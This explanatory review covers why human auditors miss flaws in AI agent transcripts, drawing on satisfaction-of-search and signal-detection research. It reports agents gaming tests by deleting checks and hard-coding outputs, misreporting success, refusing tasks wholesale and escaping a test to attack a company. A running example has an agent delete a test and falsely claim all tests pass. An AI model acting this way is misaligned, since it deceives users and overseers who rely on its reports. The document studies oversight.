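# Missed flaws in human audits of AI transcripts: satisfaction of search, rare targets and fading attention

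## What does an auditor of AI transcripts do, and what counts as a miss?

In an audit of AI transcripts, a person reads the records that AI systems leave behind to find and report flaws. A transcript is the full record of one run: the prompts, the model's reasoning text where the developer exposes it, its calls to tools such as a command line or a web browser, the results of those calls, and the final answer. A flaw is anything the auditor ought to report, such as an error, a cheat, an unsafe action or a false report. Government institutes, AI developers and independent evaluators carry out these audits. Red-teamers, who try to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses, read the transcripts of their own attempts for much the same reason.

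Auditors miss flaws, including ones in plain view. Psychologists have studied similar misses for decades in radiologists reading X-rays, volunteers searching for shapes on a screen and people watching displays for occasional signals. Three effects from that research could plausibly apply to transcripts: satisfaction of search, the low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement. No published experiment appears to have tested satisfaction of search on AI transcripts, so applying it there is an inference.

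### Why evaluators read transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, usually reports its results as pass rates. A pass rate is the fraction of attempts in which an agent, an AI model that works in a loop of actions and results, solved its task. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists four weaknesses of this measure. A pass rate doesn't show why an agent failed. Two agents with the same pass rate can differ in safety, for instance because one misreports its progress more often. Better tools or prompts might have raised the pass rate, and software bugs might have lowered it.

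*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI's fuller account of the same work, covers 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each run ten times on 71 cybersecurity tasks. In about 30% of one model's transcripts, nearly every message was a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", repeated for some 800 messages. The pass rate had counted these transcripts as failures to solve the task, although the model had never tried. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model was able to solve those tasks.

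A passing score can mislead as well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved hacking puzzles by looking up published walkthroughs and copying the answer. On another test, GPT-4o had to break into a server through one particular vulnerability. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server went offline, and the automatic grader accepted this. How evaluators handle such cases can change the main result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating.

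### Too much to read

Most of the transcripts in AISI's study had between 100 and 800 messages, and many were longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read. If all 6,390 transcripts were that length, one person would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years, to read them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) reports that the number of models and benchmarks made it infeasible to rely on manual review of every transcript, and that CAISI staff had turned to AI tools for help.

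Runs have also grown. In the computer-use runs of *AgentHorizon* (2026), the median was 121 steps and the maximum 358, while one of the longest coding sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) took more than 1,000 steps. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single research run in which the lead agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. The run generated 13 million tokens (word fragments), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. Incident investigators face similar volumes. After OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and found roughly 1,300 transcripts, Semafor reported. That is about 72 transcripts per person per day, and many of them contained millions of tokens.

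So auditors read only a sample of the material. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other bodies, advises reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. It adds that a few turns either side of a suspicious moment can be more useful than a whole transcript. But CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behavior. If 5 of 498 transcripts contain a cheat, a random sample of 50 will include none of the five about 59% of the time.

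For the three effects, a miss is a flaw that the auditor does not report in material they set out to read. The auditor may have read past the flaw or stopped before reaching it. A flaw in material that nobody set out to read is a gap in coverage, and the remedy is a better sampling plan.

### A running example

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes a billing library's refunds wrong by a cent, and to get all the tests to pass. The agent works for 600 steps, each consisting of one action and its result.

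At step 40 the agent deletes a test of refund rounding. This flaw is loud because the agent says in its reasoning that the test keeps failing, and the tool call removes the whole test. At step 310, in the middle of a long edit to another file, the agent adds a line that checks for the one input a remaining test uses and returns the figure that test expects. This second flaw is quiet because the agent doesn't mention hard-coding the output, and the line looks like the special cases common in ordinary billing code. In its closing summary the agent writes that it has fixed the rounding bug and that all the original tests pass. This is false because one original test no longer exists and another passes only because of the line added at step 310.

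Real agents have done each of these things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the integration tests as converted, with a check mark. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs, by removing checks from the code or adding logic that served only the tests.

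An auditor who read only the opening and the close of the billing run would probably find the deleted test and might question the summary, but would miss step 310. Some evidence suggests that the decisive passage often lies well before the end. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs and placed the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. However, an AI model did the annotation, and most of the runs were far shorter than 600 steps.

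### Three effects, and two other causes of a miss

Satisfaction of search occurs when finding one target in a case makes a person less likely to detect another. The term covers this effect whatever its cause, though some researchers prefer "subsequent search misses". In the billing run, an auditor finds the deleted test, writes it up, then skims the other 560 steps or reads them mainly for further deletions, and in either case misses the line at step 310.

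Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, and the low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when that share is low. An auditor who has read 200 clean transcripts in a row expects the billing run to be clean too, and assumes there is a good reason for the odd-looking special case.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as an observer spends longer on a monitoring task, regardless of what they have found so far. Our auditor may reach step 310 in the third hour of reading and miss a line they would have noticed in the first ten minutes.

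An auditor can also miss the same line for reasons unrelated to these effects. One is automation bias, or deference to a machine's advice. For example, an auditor might accept an AI reviewer's verdict that steps 300 to 320 are routine. Trusting the agent's own closing summary without checking it is closely related. Another reason is lack of expertise, since an auditor who does not know how software tests work could read step 310 slowly, fully alert, and see nothing wrong with it.

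These failures look identical from the outside because in each case the report lacks an entry for step 310. Telling them apart requires changing one condition at a time. If auditors find the hard-coded output when the transcript doesn't include the deleted test, the cause was satisfaction of search. If they find it when the same transcript arrives among many flawed ones, the cause was rarity. If they find it at the start of a session but not at the end, the cause was time on task. Withholding the AI reviewer's verdict tests for automation bias. Expertise is simpler to check, by pointing at the line and asking the auditor what it does.

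### Hits, misses and the auditor's threshold

The terms for counting errors come from signal detection theory, a branch of perception research. If a transcript contains a flaw, the auditor either reports it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If a transcript is clean, the auditor either reports a flaw anyway (a false alarm) or passes the transcript (a correct rejection). The table shows invented counts for two auditors, Ana and Ben, who read the same 1,000 transcripts, 100 of them flawed.

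| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 50 | 20 | 880 |
| Ben | 90 | 10 | 213 | 687 |

Ana's hit rate is 50% and her false-alarm rate, the share of clean transcripts she wrongly reports, is 2.2%. Ben's rates are 90% and 23.7%. Ben is no better than Ana at telling flawed transcripts from clean ones, even though his hit rate is higher.

The theory assumes that each transcript leaves the auditor with an impression of wrongness that is stronger for some transcripts than for others. Across clean transcripts these impressions form a bell curve. Across flawed ones they form a second bell curve, of the same width in the simplest version, with a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the auditor can tell flawed from clean. The criterion, c, is the strength of impression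 the auditor demands before making a report, relative to the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For Ana, z(H) is 0 and z(F) is −2.01, so d′ is 2.0 and c is 1.0. For Ben, the values are 1.28 and −0.72, so d′ is also 2.0 but c is −0.28. The two auditors are equally good at telling flawed transcripts from clean ones, but Ana misses five times as many flaws as Ben because she wants more evidence before she flags a transcript.

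Overall accuracy is no guide to which auditor is better, because an auditor who reported nothing would be right about 900 transcripts, compared with 930 for Ana and 777 for Ben. An organization's choice between them should depend on how much harm a miss does and on who has to check Ben's 303 reports, 213 of which are groundless. When CAISI was developing its AI reviewers, it deliberately began with "overzealous" ones, because staff could weed out false alarms later but could not recover behavior that no reviewer had flagged. The distinction between sensitivity and criterion also matters for explaining misses, since either a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion can raise the miss rate, and the rarity of flaws in particular may affect the criterion.

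### Three audit tasks

Whether an unreported flaw counts as a miss depends on what the auditor has to decide. Sometimes the auditor only has to decide whether a run is clean, and one flaw is enough to show that it isn't. In that case, an auditor who stops reading the billing run at step 40 and rejects it has made no mistake.

If the task is to list every flaw, the same report counts as one hit and two misses. Scoring by transcript would record a success and hide the two misses, so anyone looking for satisfaction of search has to count flaw by flaw. This is difficult partly because a transcript has no natural number of "clean places" from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. The usual solution is to count false alarms per transcript. Someone also has to decide which step counts as the location of a flaw. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure earlier than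 the step that human labelers had marked as decisive, partly because the two labels are defined differently.

A complete list also requires agreement on what belongs in it. AISI acknowledged that its manual review needed a tighter protocol and an explanation of what should count as an "issue". Borderline cases are common. CAISI found eight instances of o4-mini editing test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the edits achieved nothing because the scoring system restores those files before grading. Under such a grader, the deletion at step 40 would not have affected the billing run's score. An auditor checking whether the score is valid could reasonably leave the deletion out, but one studying how the model behaves would need to include it.

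The remaining task is to estimate how common a flaw is across many transcripts. Zhang, using an AI judge with a written rubric, found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 real coding sessions. At the other extreme, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one task set. In work of this sort no single miss matters much, but the rates of both kinds of error do. Ana would put the share of flawed transcripts at 7% and Ben at 30%, when the truth is 10%. Given an auditor's hit rate and false-alarm rate, a correction is possible:

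true share = (reported share − F) / (H − F)

For Ana this is (0.070 − 0.022) / (0.50 − 0.022), or 10%, and Ben's figures give the same answer. But an audit team can learn H and F only from transcripts whose flaws it already knows.

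## Does finding one flaw make people miss another?

In image searches, finding one target tends to make people miss others they would otherwise have found. A common way of calculating this effect exaggerates it, so many published figures are too high. The evidence comes from searches of X-rays, displays of letters and photographs with hidden faces.

### Adding a nodule to an X-ray

The radiologist W. J. Tuddenham raised the problem in 1962, and M. J. Smith discussed it in a 1967 book on diagnostic error. Their explanation gave the effect its name, "satisfaction of search": a radiologist reads an image to learn whether anything is wrong with it, so after finding one abnormality, the radiologist is satisfied and stops looking. According to the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), nobody tested this idea for about 30 years.

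*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, 1990) tested whether one abnormality makes readers miss another by using two versions of each chest X-ray. One version showed only the patient's own abnormality, and the other was identical except for a simulated nodule, a small round spot, added elsewhere in the image. The researchers scored only the readers' responses to the patient's own abnormality, so any difference between the versions had to come from the nodule. Hospital records could not have answered the question, because patients with two abnormalities differ from patients with one in many ways, and the second abnormality may be fainter.

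The readers also rated their confidence, so the researchers could draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold a reader might use, from lenient to strict. A larger area under the curve means the reader is better at telling abnormal from normal, whatever the threshold. Accuracy on the patients' own abnormalities fell when the nodule was present, on both measures Berbaum calculated (p = 0.025 and p = 0.017). The evidence for this fall was weaker when all the readers' ratings were pooled into one curve (p = 0.080 and p = 0.047).

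*Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, 1998) again found that radiologists detected fewer of the patients' own abnormalities when nodules were added to chest X-rays. The review by Adamo and colleagues lists similar findings for X-rays of the abdomen, the skeleton and patients with multiple injuries, and attributes up to a third of errors in some kinds of reading to the effect. There are exceptions. According to the title of a 2012 study by Berbaum's group, cited in the handbook chapter *Satisfaction of Search in Radiology* (2018), a serious skeletal injury may not cause readers to miss subtle fractures.

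### Seeing less or reporting less

When adding a nodule to an image leads radiologists to report fewer other abnormalities, researchers call it a Type I effect if the radiologists' sensitivity has fallen and a Type II effect if they have only adopted a stricter criterion for reporting an abnormality.

Suppose readers report 70% of abnormalities when there is no nodule and wrongly flag 10% of normal images. Adding a nodule lowers their hit rate to 55%. If their false-alarm rate stays at 10%, d′ falls from 1.8 to 1.4, and the effect is Type I. If their false-alarm rate drops to 5%, d′ remains at about 1.8 and only the criterion has changed, so the effect is Type II. In both cases, readers miss 45% of these abnormalities when a nodule is present.

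Recent chest studies have mostly found Type II satisfaction of search. In Berbaum and Krupinski's *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, adding nodules did not significantly change readers' accuracy on the other abnormalities (p = 0.93) but made readers more reluctant to report those abnormalities (p < 0.001). *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* (2016) found the same reluctance when 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without.

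It is not clear when or why this change happened. Berbaum and Krupinski suggest that radiologists' training and practice may have changed. But when they reanalyzed the early studies, they found a stricter threshold there too, along with the loss of accuracy. Adamo and colleagues class those early results as mainly Type I, which may make the contrast with later studies look sharper than it was.

Either type could occur in an audit. In the billing run, an auditor with a Type I problem would find the deleted test and then fail to notice the hard-coded output at step 310. An auditor with a Type II problem would notice that output and half suspect it, but leave it out of a report that already contained a more obvious flaw.

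### From X-rays to letters

Radiologists are scarce and busy, and X-rays are hard to manipulate, so Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) studied the question in a psychology laboratory. In *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, they report ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images, the first demonstration of the effect outside radiology.

In the usual version of the task, people look for T shapes among similar-looking L shapes. Some of the Ts are dark gray and easy to see, while others are pale. The experimenter compares how often people find a pale T when it is the only target with how often they find it when the display also contains a dark T. Adamo and colleagues note that, in the same set of experiments, people also missed second targets when both were pale, so the effect does not depend on one target being darker than the other.

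The size of the effect depended on how common each kind of target was, on time pressure and rewards, and on how many targets people expected. Fleck and colleagues suggested that a baggage screener who spots a water bottle might similarly miss a box cutter. They concluded that the effect arises when searchers think a particular target is unlikely and are under pressure to be efficient. Both conditions seem likely in an audit with a long queue of transcripts and few known examples of a given flaw.

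Not every striking miss is an example of satisfaction of search. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes how his team inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan. Only 4 of 24 radiologists looking for lung nodules reported it. To show satisfaction of search, the researchers would have needed to find that more radiologists noticed the same gorilla in a scan without nodules.

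### Faces in a forest

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, combined Berbaum's control over the images with a task anyone can do. They hid semi-transparent happy and angry faces in photographs of forests and jungles. They used a computer program to compare each face with every part of the photograph, then placed faint faces where the background resembled them most and salient faces where it resembled them less.

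Each of the 36 main scenes came in three otherwise identical versions, called a matched triplet: one with a salient face and a faint face, one with only the salient face, and one with only the faint face. Matched triplets improve on Berbaum's pairs because they also show how often people find the salient target when it is the only one. The 60 lay participants were in three groups, and each group saw a different version of a given scene, so nobody saw the same forest twice. Another 24 scenes contained either one salient face or none.

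Participants clicked on each face they found, rated their confidence that it was there and judged its expression. They then resumed searching until they were satisfied they had found everything. They had 30 minutes for 60 scenes. The researchers also tested 18 radiologists at a conference in Vienna, who had 15 minutes for 30 scenes.

| | Faint face alone | Faint face beside a salient one | Difference |
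|---|---|---|---|
| 60 lay participants | 58.3% | 48.1% | 10.2 points |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% | 18.5 points |

Lay participants found the salient face 95% of the time in either kind of scene, so the drop in detection was limited to the faint face. They clicked on places without a face in only 4.6% of the single-face versions and 3.2% of the two-face versions. With so few false alarms, it is hard to tell whether the salient face reduced people's sensitivity or made them stricter about reporting a face. People also stopped searching sooner after a find, which is relevant to the cause of the effect.

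The radiologists' result is much less certain than the lay participants'. Hollingworth and colleagues had calculated that they needed about 40 people for a reliable test, and they treated the 18 radiologists as a supplement. Each radiologist saw only six scenes of each main type, so the rates of 68.5% and 50.0% represent 74 and 54 faces found out of 108. The lay participants found 420 and 346 out of 720.

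The time limit may also have inflated the radiologists' figure. They averaged 26.9 seconds on each scene, close to the 30 seconds available, and one overran by four minutes. Lay participants averaged 18.6 seconds and all finished in time, so time pressure is less likely to explain their result. Radiologists also don't train to find ghosts in a forest. Their result shows that experience of searching medical images does not protect people in an unfamiliar search, but it doesn't show how radiologists would do with real scans.

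### How the arithmetic can create an effect

The comparison of 58.3% with 48.1% uses every trial, including those in which people found the faint face first. In those trials, finding the salient face can't have made people miss the faint one. Many psychologists therefore kept only the trials in which people found the easy target first. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) showed in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that this selection biases the result.

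The lay participants' results in the two-face scenes show where the bias comes from:

| Outcome in scenes with both faces | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Found both, salient face first | 41.1% |
| Found both, faint face first | 5.6% |
| Found only the salient face | 48.3% |
| Found only the faint face | 1.4% |
| Found neither | 3.6% |

The trials in which people found the salient face first, or found only that face, comprise the 41.1% in which they also found the faint face and the 48.3% in which they missed it. The faint face's detection rate in these trials is 41.1 / (41.1 + 48.3), or 46%. But leaving out the trials in which people found the faint face first excludes only successes. The faint face also tended to be easiest to find in the excluded trials, and the 58.3% for faint faces alone still includes such easy finds.

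So the detection rate would fall even if finding one face had no influence on finding the other. Becker and colleagues worked out by how much. Let L be the detection rate for the faint target alone, and B the rate for the salient target alone. Let q be the share of double finds in which the salient target came first. If the two finds are independent, people find both targets with the salient one first on a proportion LBq of trials. They find only the salient one on a proportion B(1 − L). The expected detection rate for the faint target in the retained trials is then:

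expected rate = LBq / [LBq + B(1 − L)] = Lq / (Lq + 1 − L)

B cancels out, so the correction depends only on how hard the faint target is and how often it comes second. If people always find the salient target first, q is 1 and the expected rate is L. The bias grows as the order becomes less predictable.

For the lay participants, L is 0.583 and q is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88, so the formula gives 0.513 / 0.930, or about 55%. Hollingworth and colleagues calculated the expected rate for each participant and averaged the results. The average was 55.4%, and the observed rate was 46.2%, so the real shortfall is about 9 points. Comparing 46.2% directly with 58.3% would give a shortfall of 12 points, about a quarter of which would be bias. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate was 47.4%, so most of their drop remains after the correction.

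L comes from the scenes with a single target because the detection rate from two-target trials already includes any harm done by the first find. The review by Adamo and colleagues prints the formula with the two-target rate instead. With 0.481 instead of 0.583, the expected rate for the lay participants would be about 45%, slightly below what they achieved, and the effect would seem to disappear.

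### What survives the correction

Some published effects may be entirely due to this bias. Becker and colleagues reanalyzed two of their own experiments, in which a total of 59 students had searched for Ts and Os among other letters. The usual measure showed a statistically significant effect in both experiments. After they corrected for the bias, neither effect was significant, and the data favored no effect by at least 4.5 to 1.

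They then examined a letter search by Adamo's group that had produced a larger effect. The table gives the size of that effect under different methods as Cohen's d, which here is the average drop relative to how much the drop varied between people.

| How the effect was calculated | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| All two-target trials, compared with single targets | 0.79 |
| Only trials where people found the easy target first, compared with all single targets | 1.63 |
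| The same trials, compared with single targets in matched displays | 1.50 |
| The same trials, compared with Becker's expected rate | 0.95 |

An alternative version of Becker's method, which uses response times to single targets to predict the order in which people find targets, gave 0.79. The effect in this experiment was therefore real, but the usual method had made it look nearly twice as large.

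Matched displays did little to remove the bias, even though the single-target displays had exactly the same layout. Matching would work if layout alone determined which target a person found first, but the same person may happen to look at a pale T at once on one occasion and overlook it on another. Becker and colleagues checked this using the layouts in which people found the pale target first in two-target displays. When the two targets were shown separately, people responded faster to the pale one in fewer than half of those layouts. Matched triplets keep the images comparable, but they don't make it safe to discard trials based on which target people found first.

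Parts of the radiology literature have a similar problem. The analysis of Berbaum's 1990 experiment included every case, so its result does not depend on a biased selection. In his group's 1994 study of fractures, however, the effect was significant only when the researchers restricted the analysis to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the added abnormality. Becker and colleagues point out that the discarded cases probably included many in which readers had found the other abnormality. They could not say how many published effects are spurious, because most papers do not report the figures needed for the correction.

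### Experienced readers and virtual mammograms

Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) reported a large effect in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*. They tested 34 residents, fellows and radiologists with breast imaging experience and 42 undergraduates with none. Participants searched computer-generated mammograms for up to two lesions, either masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). There were 15 matched triplets and seven images without lesions.

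Participants found 52.2% of the lesions shown alone, but only 29.6% of second lesions after finding a first. The 22.6-point drop was about the same for experienced and novice readers. However, novices found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind as the first and only 18.9% of those of the other kind, while experienced readers found about 29% to 30% of both.

The 22.6-point figure is probably too high. Adamo and colleagues compared second lesions with the same lesions in matched single-lesion images, the method that had removed little of the bias in the letter search. The bias could be large here because readers could find either lesion first. A rough upper estimate of the bias comes from assuming that the two lesions in an image were equally hard to find and that chance decided which one a reader noticed first. If so, q would be 0.5, and with L at 0.522, readers would find about 35% of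 second lesions without any satisfaction of search. The observed 29.6% would be only 6 points lower. The real effect is probably larger than 6 points because layout must account for some of the difficulty, but the published figures are not enough to determine by how much.

The comparison between experienced and novice readers also needs caution. The experienced readers were faster but found no more lesions overall. They clicked on places without a lesion in 56.4% of trials, compared with 62.5% for the novices. All the masses had the same shape and size, as did all the calcifications, so novices could learn what to look for during practice. Nobody had checked how closely the images resembled real mammograms for human readers. The results suggest that experience does not eliminate the effect, but they are weak evidence that experts and novices would be equally prone to it in a task that draws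 on the experts' knowledge. It is also unclear whether auditors who know a codebase well would be as prone to it as those who don't.

### The same bias in audit logs

An audit team's records omit the flaws its auditors missed. The team would therefore reproduce the bias if it tried to measure satisfaction of search by counting how often auditors who logged an obvious flaw first went on to log a subtle one.

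Suppose a team has 200 transcripts that contain only a quiet flaw, such as the hard-coded output in the billing run, and 200 that also contain a loud one, such as the deleted test. The team knows where all the flaws are. Auditors find the quiet flaw in 100 (50%) of the first 200 transcripts. In the other 200, they find the loud flaw 90% of the time, and finding one flaw has no effect on finding the other. They therefore find both flaws in 90 of these transcripts, only the loud one in 90, only the quiet one in 10 and neither in 10.

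Suppose auditors logged the loud flaw first in 60 of the 90 transcripts where they found both. An analyst who keeps only the transcripts where the loud flaw was the first or only entry will count 60 quiet flaws found and 90 missed. The detection rate will appear to have dropped from 50% to 40%, about as large a drop as among Hollingworth's lay participants, but the drop comes entirely from the selection. Becker's formula, with L at 0.5 and q at two-thirds, also gives an expected rate of 40%. Counting every quiet flaw in the second set, regardless of order, gives 100 out of 200, which correctly shows no effect.

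People often read transcripts from beginning to end, which complicates the analysis. If the quiet flaw is at step 40 and the loud one at step 310, an auditor who catches the quiet flaw logs it first, and the transcript drops out of the analysis. An auditor who misses it and then logs the loud flaw keeps the transcript in as a "missed second flaw", even though the auditor passed the quiet flaw before finding anything. When auditors read in order, the team can avoid this by selecting transcripts in which the loud flaw comes before the quiet one, regardless of what anyone logged. If auditors jump around, the team would need a record of which steps they read and when.

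A more basic limitation of ordinary logs is that L can't be calculated without knowing which flaws the transcripts contain. A log full of single-flaw reports doesn't show that auditors overlook second flaws, because most of the transcripts may have contained only one.

Comparing unrelated transcripts would also bring back the problem that Berbaum's design solved. Runs with a loud flaw may be longer or more confusing than runs without one, which could make a quiet flaw harder to find for reasons unrelated to the loud one. The equivalent of a matched triplet would be three versions of the billing run, one with only the deleted test, one with only the hard-coded output, and one with both. These are harder to make than three versions of a forest photograph, where a face can be removed without changing the rest of the picture. Restoring the deleted test at step 40 could change later test results,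 the agent's reasoning about them and the truth of its closing summary. Whoever prepared the versions would have to make those later steps consistent without making the line at step 310 easier or harder to notice.

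## Why would a first find hide a second?

After finding one target, a person may stop looking too soon, look mainly for more of the same, or be too occupied with the first target to notice the next. Psychologists call these explanations early termination, perceptual set and resource depletion. Each has some experimental support, and more than one could apply in the same search. They predict misses in different parts of a transcript, so the strength of the evidence for each matters.

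### Stopping too soon

The original "satisfaction" explanation is early termination, in which radiologists stop searching because the first find satisfies them. If this happens, they should finish sooner when an X-ray contains a nodule. In 1991, Berbaum's group found no significant difference in total reading time between chest X-rays with an added nodule and the same X-rays without it, even though radiologists missed more of the patients' own abnormalities when the nodule was there. Many researchers concluded that early termination was at most a minor cause.

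The weakness of this test is that total reading time includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the nodule. Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted reporting time in their search for faces in forests. They compared two sets of trials in which lay participants missed the faint face:

| Trials in which people missed the faint face | Time spent searching | Total time, including reports |
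|---|---|---|
| Faint face was the only one in the scene | 16.5 s | 16.9 s |
| Person had found a salient face in the same scene | 12.8 s | 16.9 s |

People searched for almost four seconds less when they had found a face, but they spent about that much time reporting it. Equal total times, like those in the 1991 study, therefore don't rule out a shorter search.

The 18 radiologists in the forest task also stopped sooner after finding a face. Their trials lasted 21.2 seconds when they found only the salient face and 31.9 seconds when they missed a faint face that appeared alone. The first figure includes reporting time, so the gap in search time was probably wider.

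A 2013 study by Berbaum's group found a similar trade-off in chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices. When the researchers added a nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on the others, with no significant change in the total. Most of the readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might behave differently. Samuel and colleagues (1995) found shorter total reading times for X-rays with more than one abnormality, but gave readers only 30 seconds per image. According to Adamo and colleagues' review, readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, which makes the result hard to interpret.

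The main evidence against early termination comes from eye tracking. People searching for letters usually go on looking at other items after the first find. This rules out only an extreme version of early termination, in which people stop at once. Hollingworth's lay participants searched for about nine more seconds after finding the salient face, and that was still too short. However, 48 of the 60 scenes contained at least one face, so someone who had found nothing had good reason to keep going. The timings show that people stop earlier after a find, but not whether stopping then is a mistake.

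### What differences between people can show

If early stopping causes the misses, people who stop earlier should miss more. Hollingworth and colleagues measured how long each lay participant kept searching scenes with a single, salient face after finding it. Participants' averages ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (r = 0.54). Their detection of faint faces also dropped less when a salient face was present (r = −0.32).

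The first correlation could reflect thoroughness, since careful people would find more faint faces in any scene. The second is more informative because it uses the drop in each person's detection rate when the salient face was present, which removes much of the difference in general ability. But it is fairly weak. Squaring −0.32 gives about 0.10, so search time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that drop. The true relationship may be stronger, because each person's drop was calculated from only 12 scenes of each kind, so it is noisy.

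Neither correlation shows that searching longer would help a particular person. Those who searched longer may have been more motivated, or may have thought a second face more likely. In his doctoral dissertation, *Grabbing Your Attention*, Adamo (2016) reports a similar correlation in letter searches and rules out differences in sustained attention as the explanation. People who stopped sooner after a find missed more second targets even after he and his colleagues adjusted for scores on a separate test of that ability. A direct test would randomly assign people to search for a longer or shorter time after a find, then compare their misses.

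Ending a search early could also explain some results that look like a change in criterion. A reader who examines less of an image has fewer chances to report either a real abnormality or a false one. Both rates fall, so a signal detection analysis shows a stricter criterion, even though the reader would still accept the same evidence as before. This might account for some of the reluctance that recent chest studies found. But Adamo and colleagues note in their review that a change in viewing time does not seem to explain why the later studies differ from the early ones.

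### Looking for more of the same

According to the perceptual-set explanation, the first find changes what a person is looking for. A radiologist who has just found a fracture becomes quicker to notice other fractures and slower to notice a tumor.

Letter-search experiments gave this idea little support. People missed pale Ts even after finding another pale one, and in a later study it made no difference whether two Ts were rotated the same way. But these experiments used only one or two kinds of target, so people may have kept every kind in mind throughout. If so, the first find would have had little effect on what they looked for next.

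Adamo and his colleagues therefore turned to data from a mobile app that simulated airport baggage screening and had close to 100 possible targets. Players missed fewer second targets when the two items were the same color, and also when they belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. The category result is more relevant to transcripts, where two flaws rarely look alike but may be of the same type.

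The reduction was largest when the two items were identical, but players still missed some identical second items. Adamo and colleagues conclude from this in their review that perceptual set can't be the only cause. Their argument is weaker than it appears, because when two targets are identical, chance plays a larger part in which one a person finds first, and this increases the bias that Becker and colleagues identified. The app studies were published before Becker and colleagues' correction, so some of the apparent effect for identical items may be an artifact.

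The virtual mammograms, in which novices but not experienced readers missed more second lesions of the other kind, provide a further test. Adamo and colleagues also measured the time between finding the first lesion and finding the second:

| | Second lesion of the same kind | Second lesion of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.8 s | 10.8 s |
| Experienced readers | 3.9 s | 5.7 s |

Both groups were slower to find a lesion of the other kind, which suggests that the first find influenced the experienced readers too. The experienced readers may have recovered faster because they knew that masses and calcifications often occur together. These times exclude 22 of the 76 participants, who did not find a second lesion in one or both conditions.

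The difference could also arise if, for example, masses were easier to see than calcifications. In an image with one of each, people would usually find the mass first, so the second lesion would usually be the calcification. In images with two of a kind, the second lesion would be a mass half the time. People would therefore take longer to find the second lesion in mixed images, and miss it more often, even if the first find didn't influence what they were looking for. Comparing masses only with masses and calcifications only with calcifications would remove this problem.

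### Being occupied with the first find

Attention is limited, and so is working memory, the small store of information a person keeps in mind for immediate use. The resource-depletion explanation is that recognizing the first target and remembering where it is may use some of this capacity, leaving less for the next target.

The best evidence involves the attentional blink. When people watch a rapid stream of letters and numbers, shown one at a time, those who spot one target often miss another that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds later. Adamo looked for the same lapse by tracking the eyes of 28 people as they searched at their own pace for dark and pale Ts among Ls. After finding the dark T, people were less likely to recognize the pale one if their eyes reached it 135 to 405 milliseconds after leaving the dark one than if they reached it about a second after. So a person can look straight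 at a target and fail to recognize it because another has just occupied their attention.

Nearby clutter makes this worse. In a letter search with 90 participants, Adamo found that people detected 72.4% of pale second targets with no other items nearby, but 67.5% of those with two. Clutter made no difference when the pale T was the only target, but people found about 94% of those, which left little room for clutter to reduce detection. Stopping the search early is unlikely to explain the drop for second targets, because people spent about 6.6 seconds on the display after the first find whether or not the second target was in a cluttered spot.

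Körner, Braunstein and colleagues (2014), in *Sequential effects in continued visual search*, recorded brain activity while people searched for two identical targets. After they found the first, their brains responded differently to the next three non-targets they looked at. This fits the idea that finding a target has an aftereffect, but it doesn't show that the aftereffect makes people miss anything.

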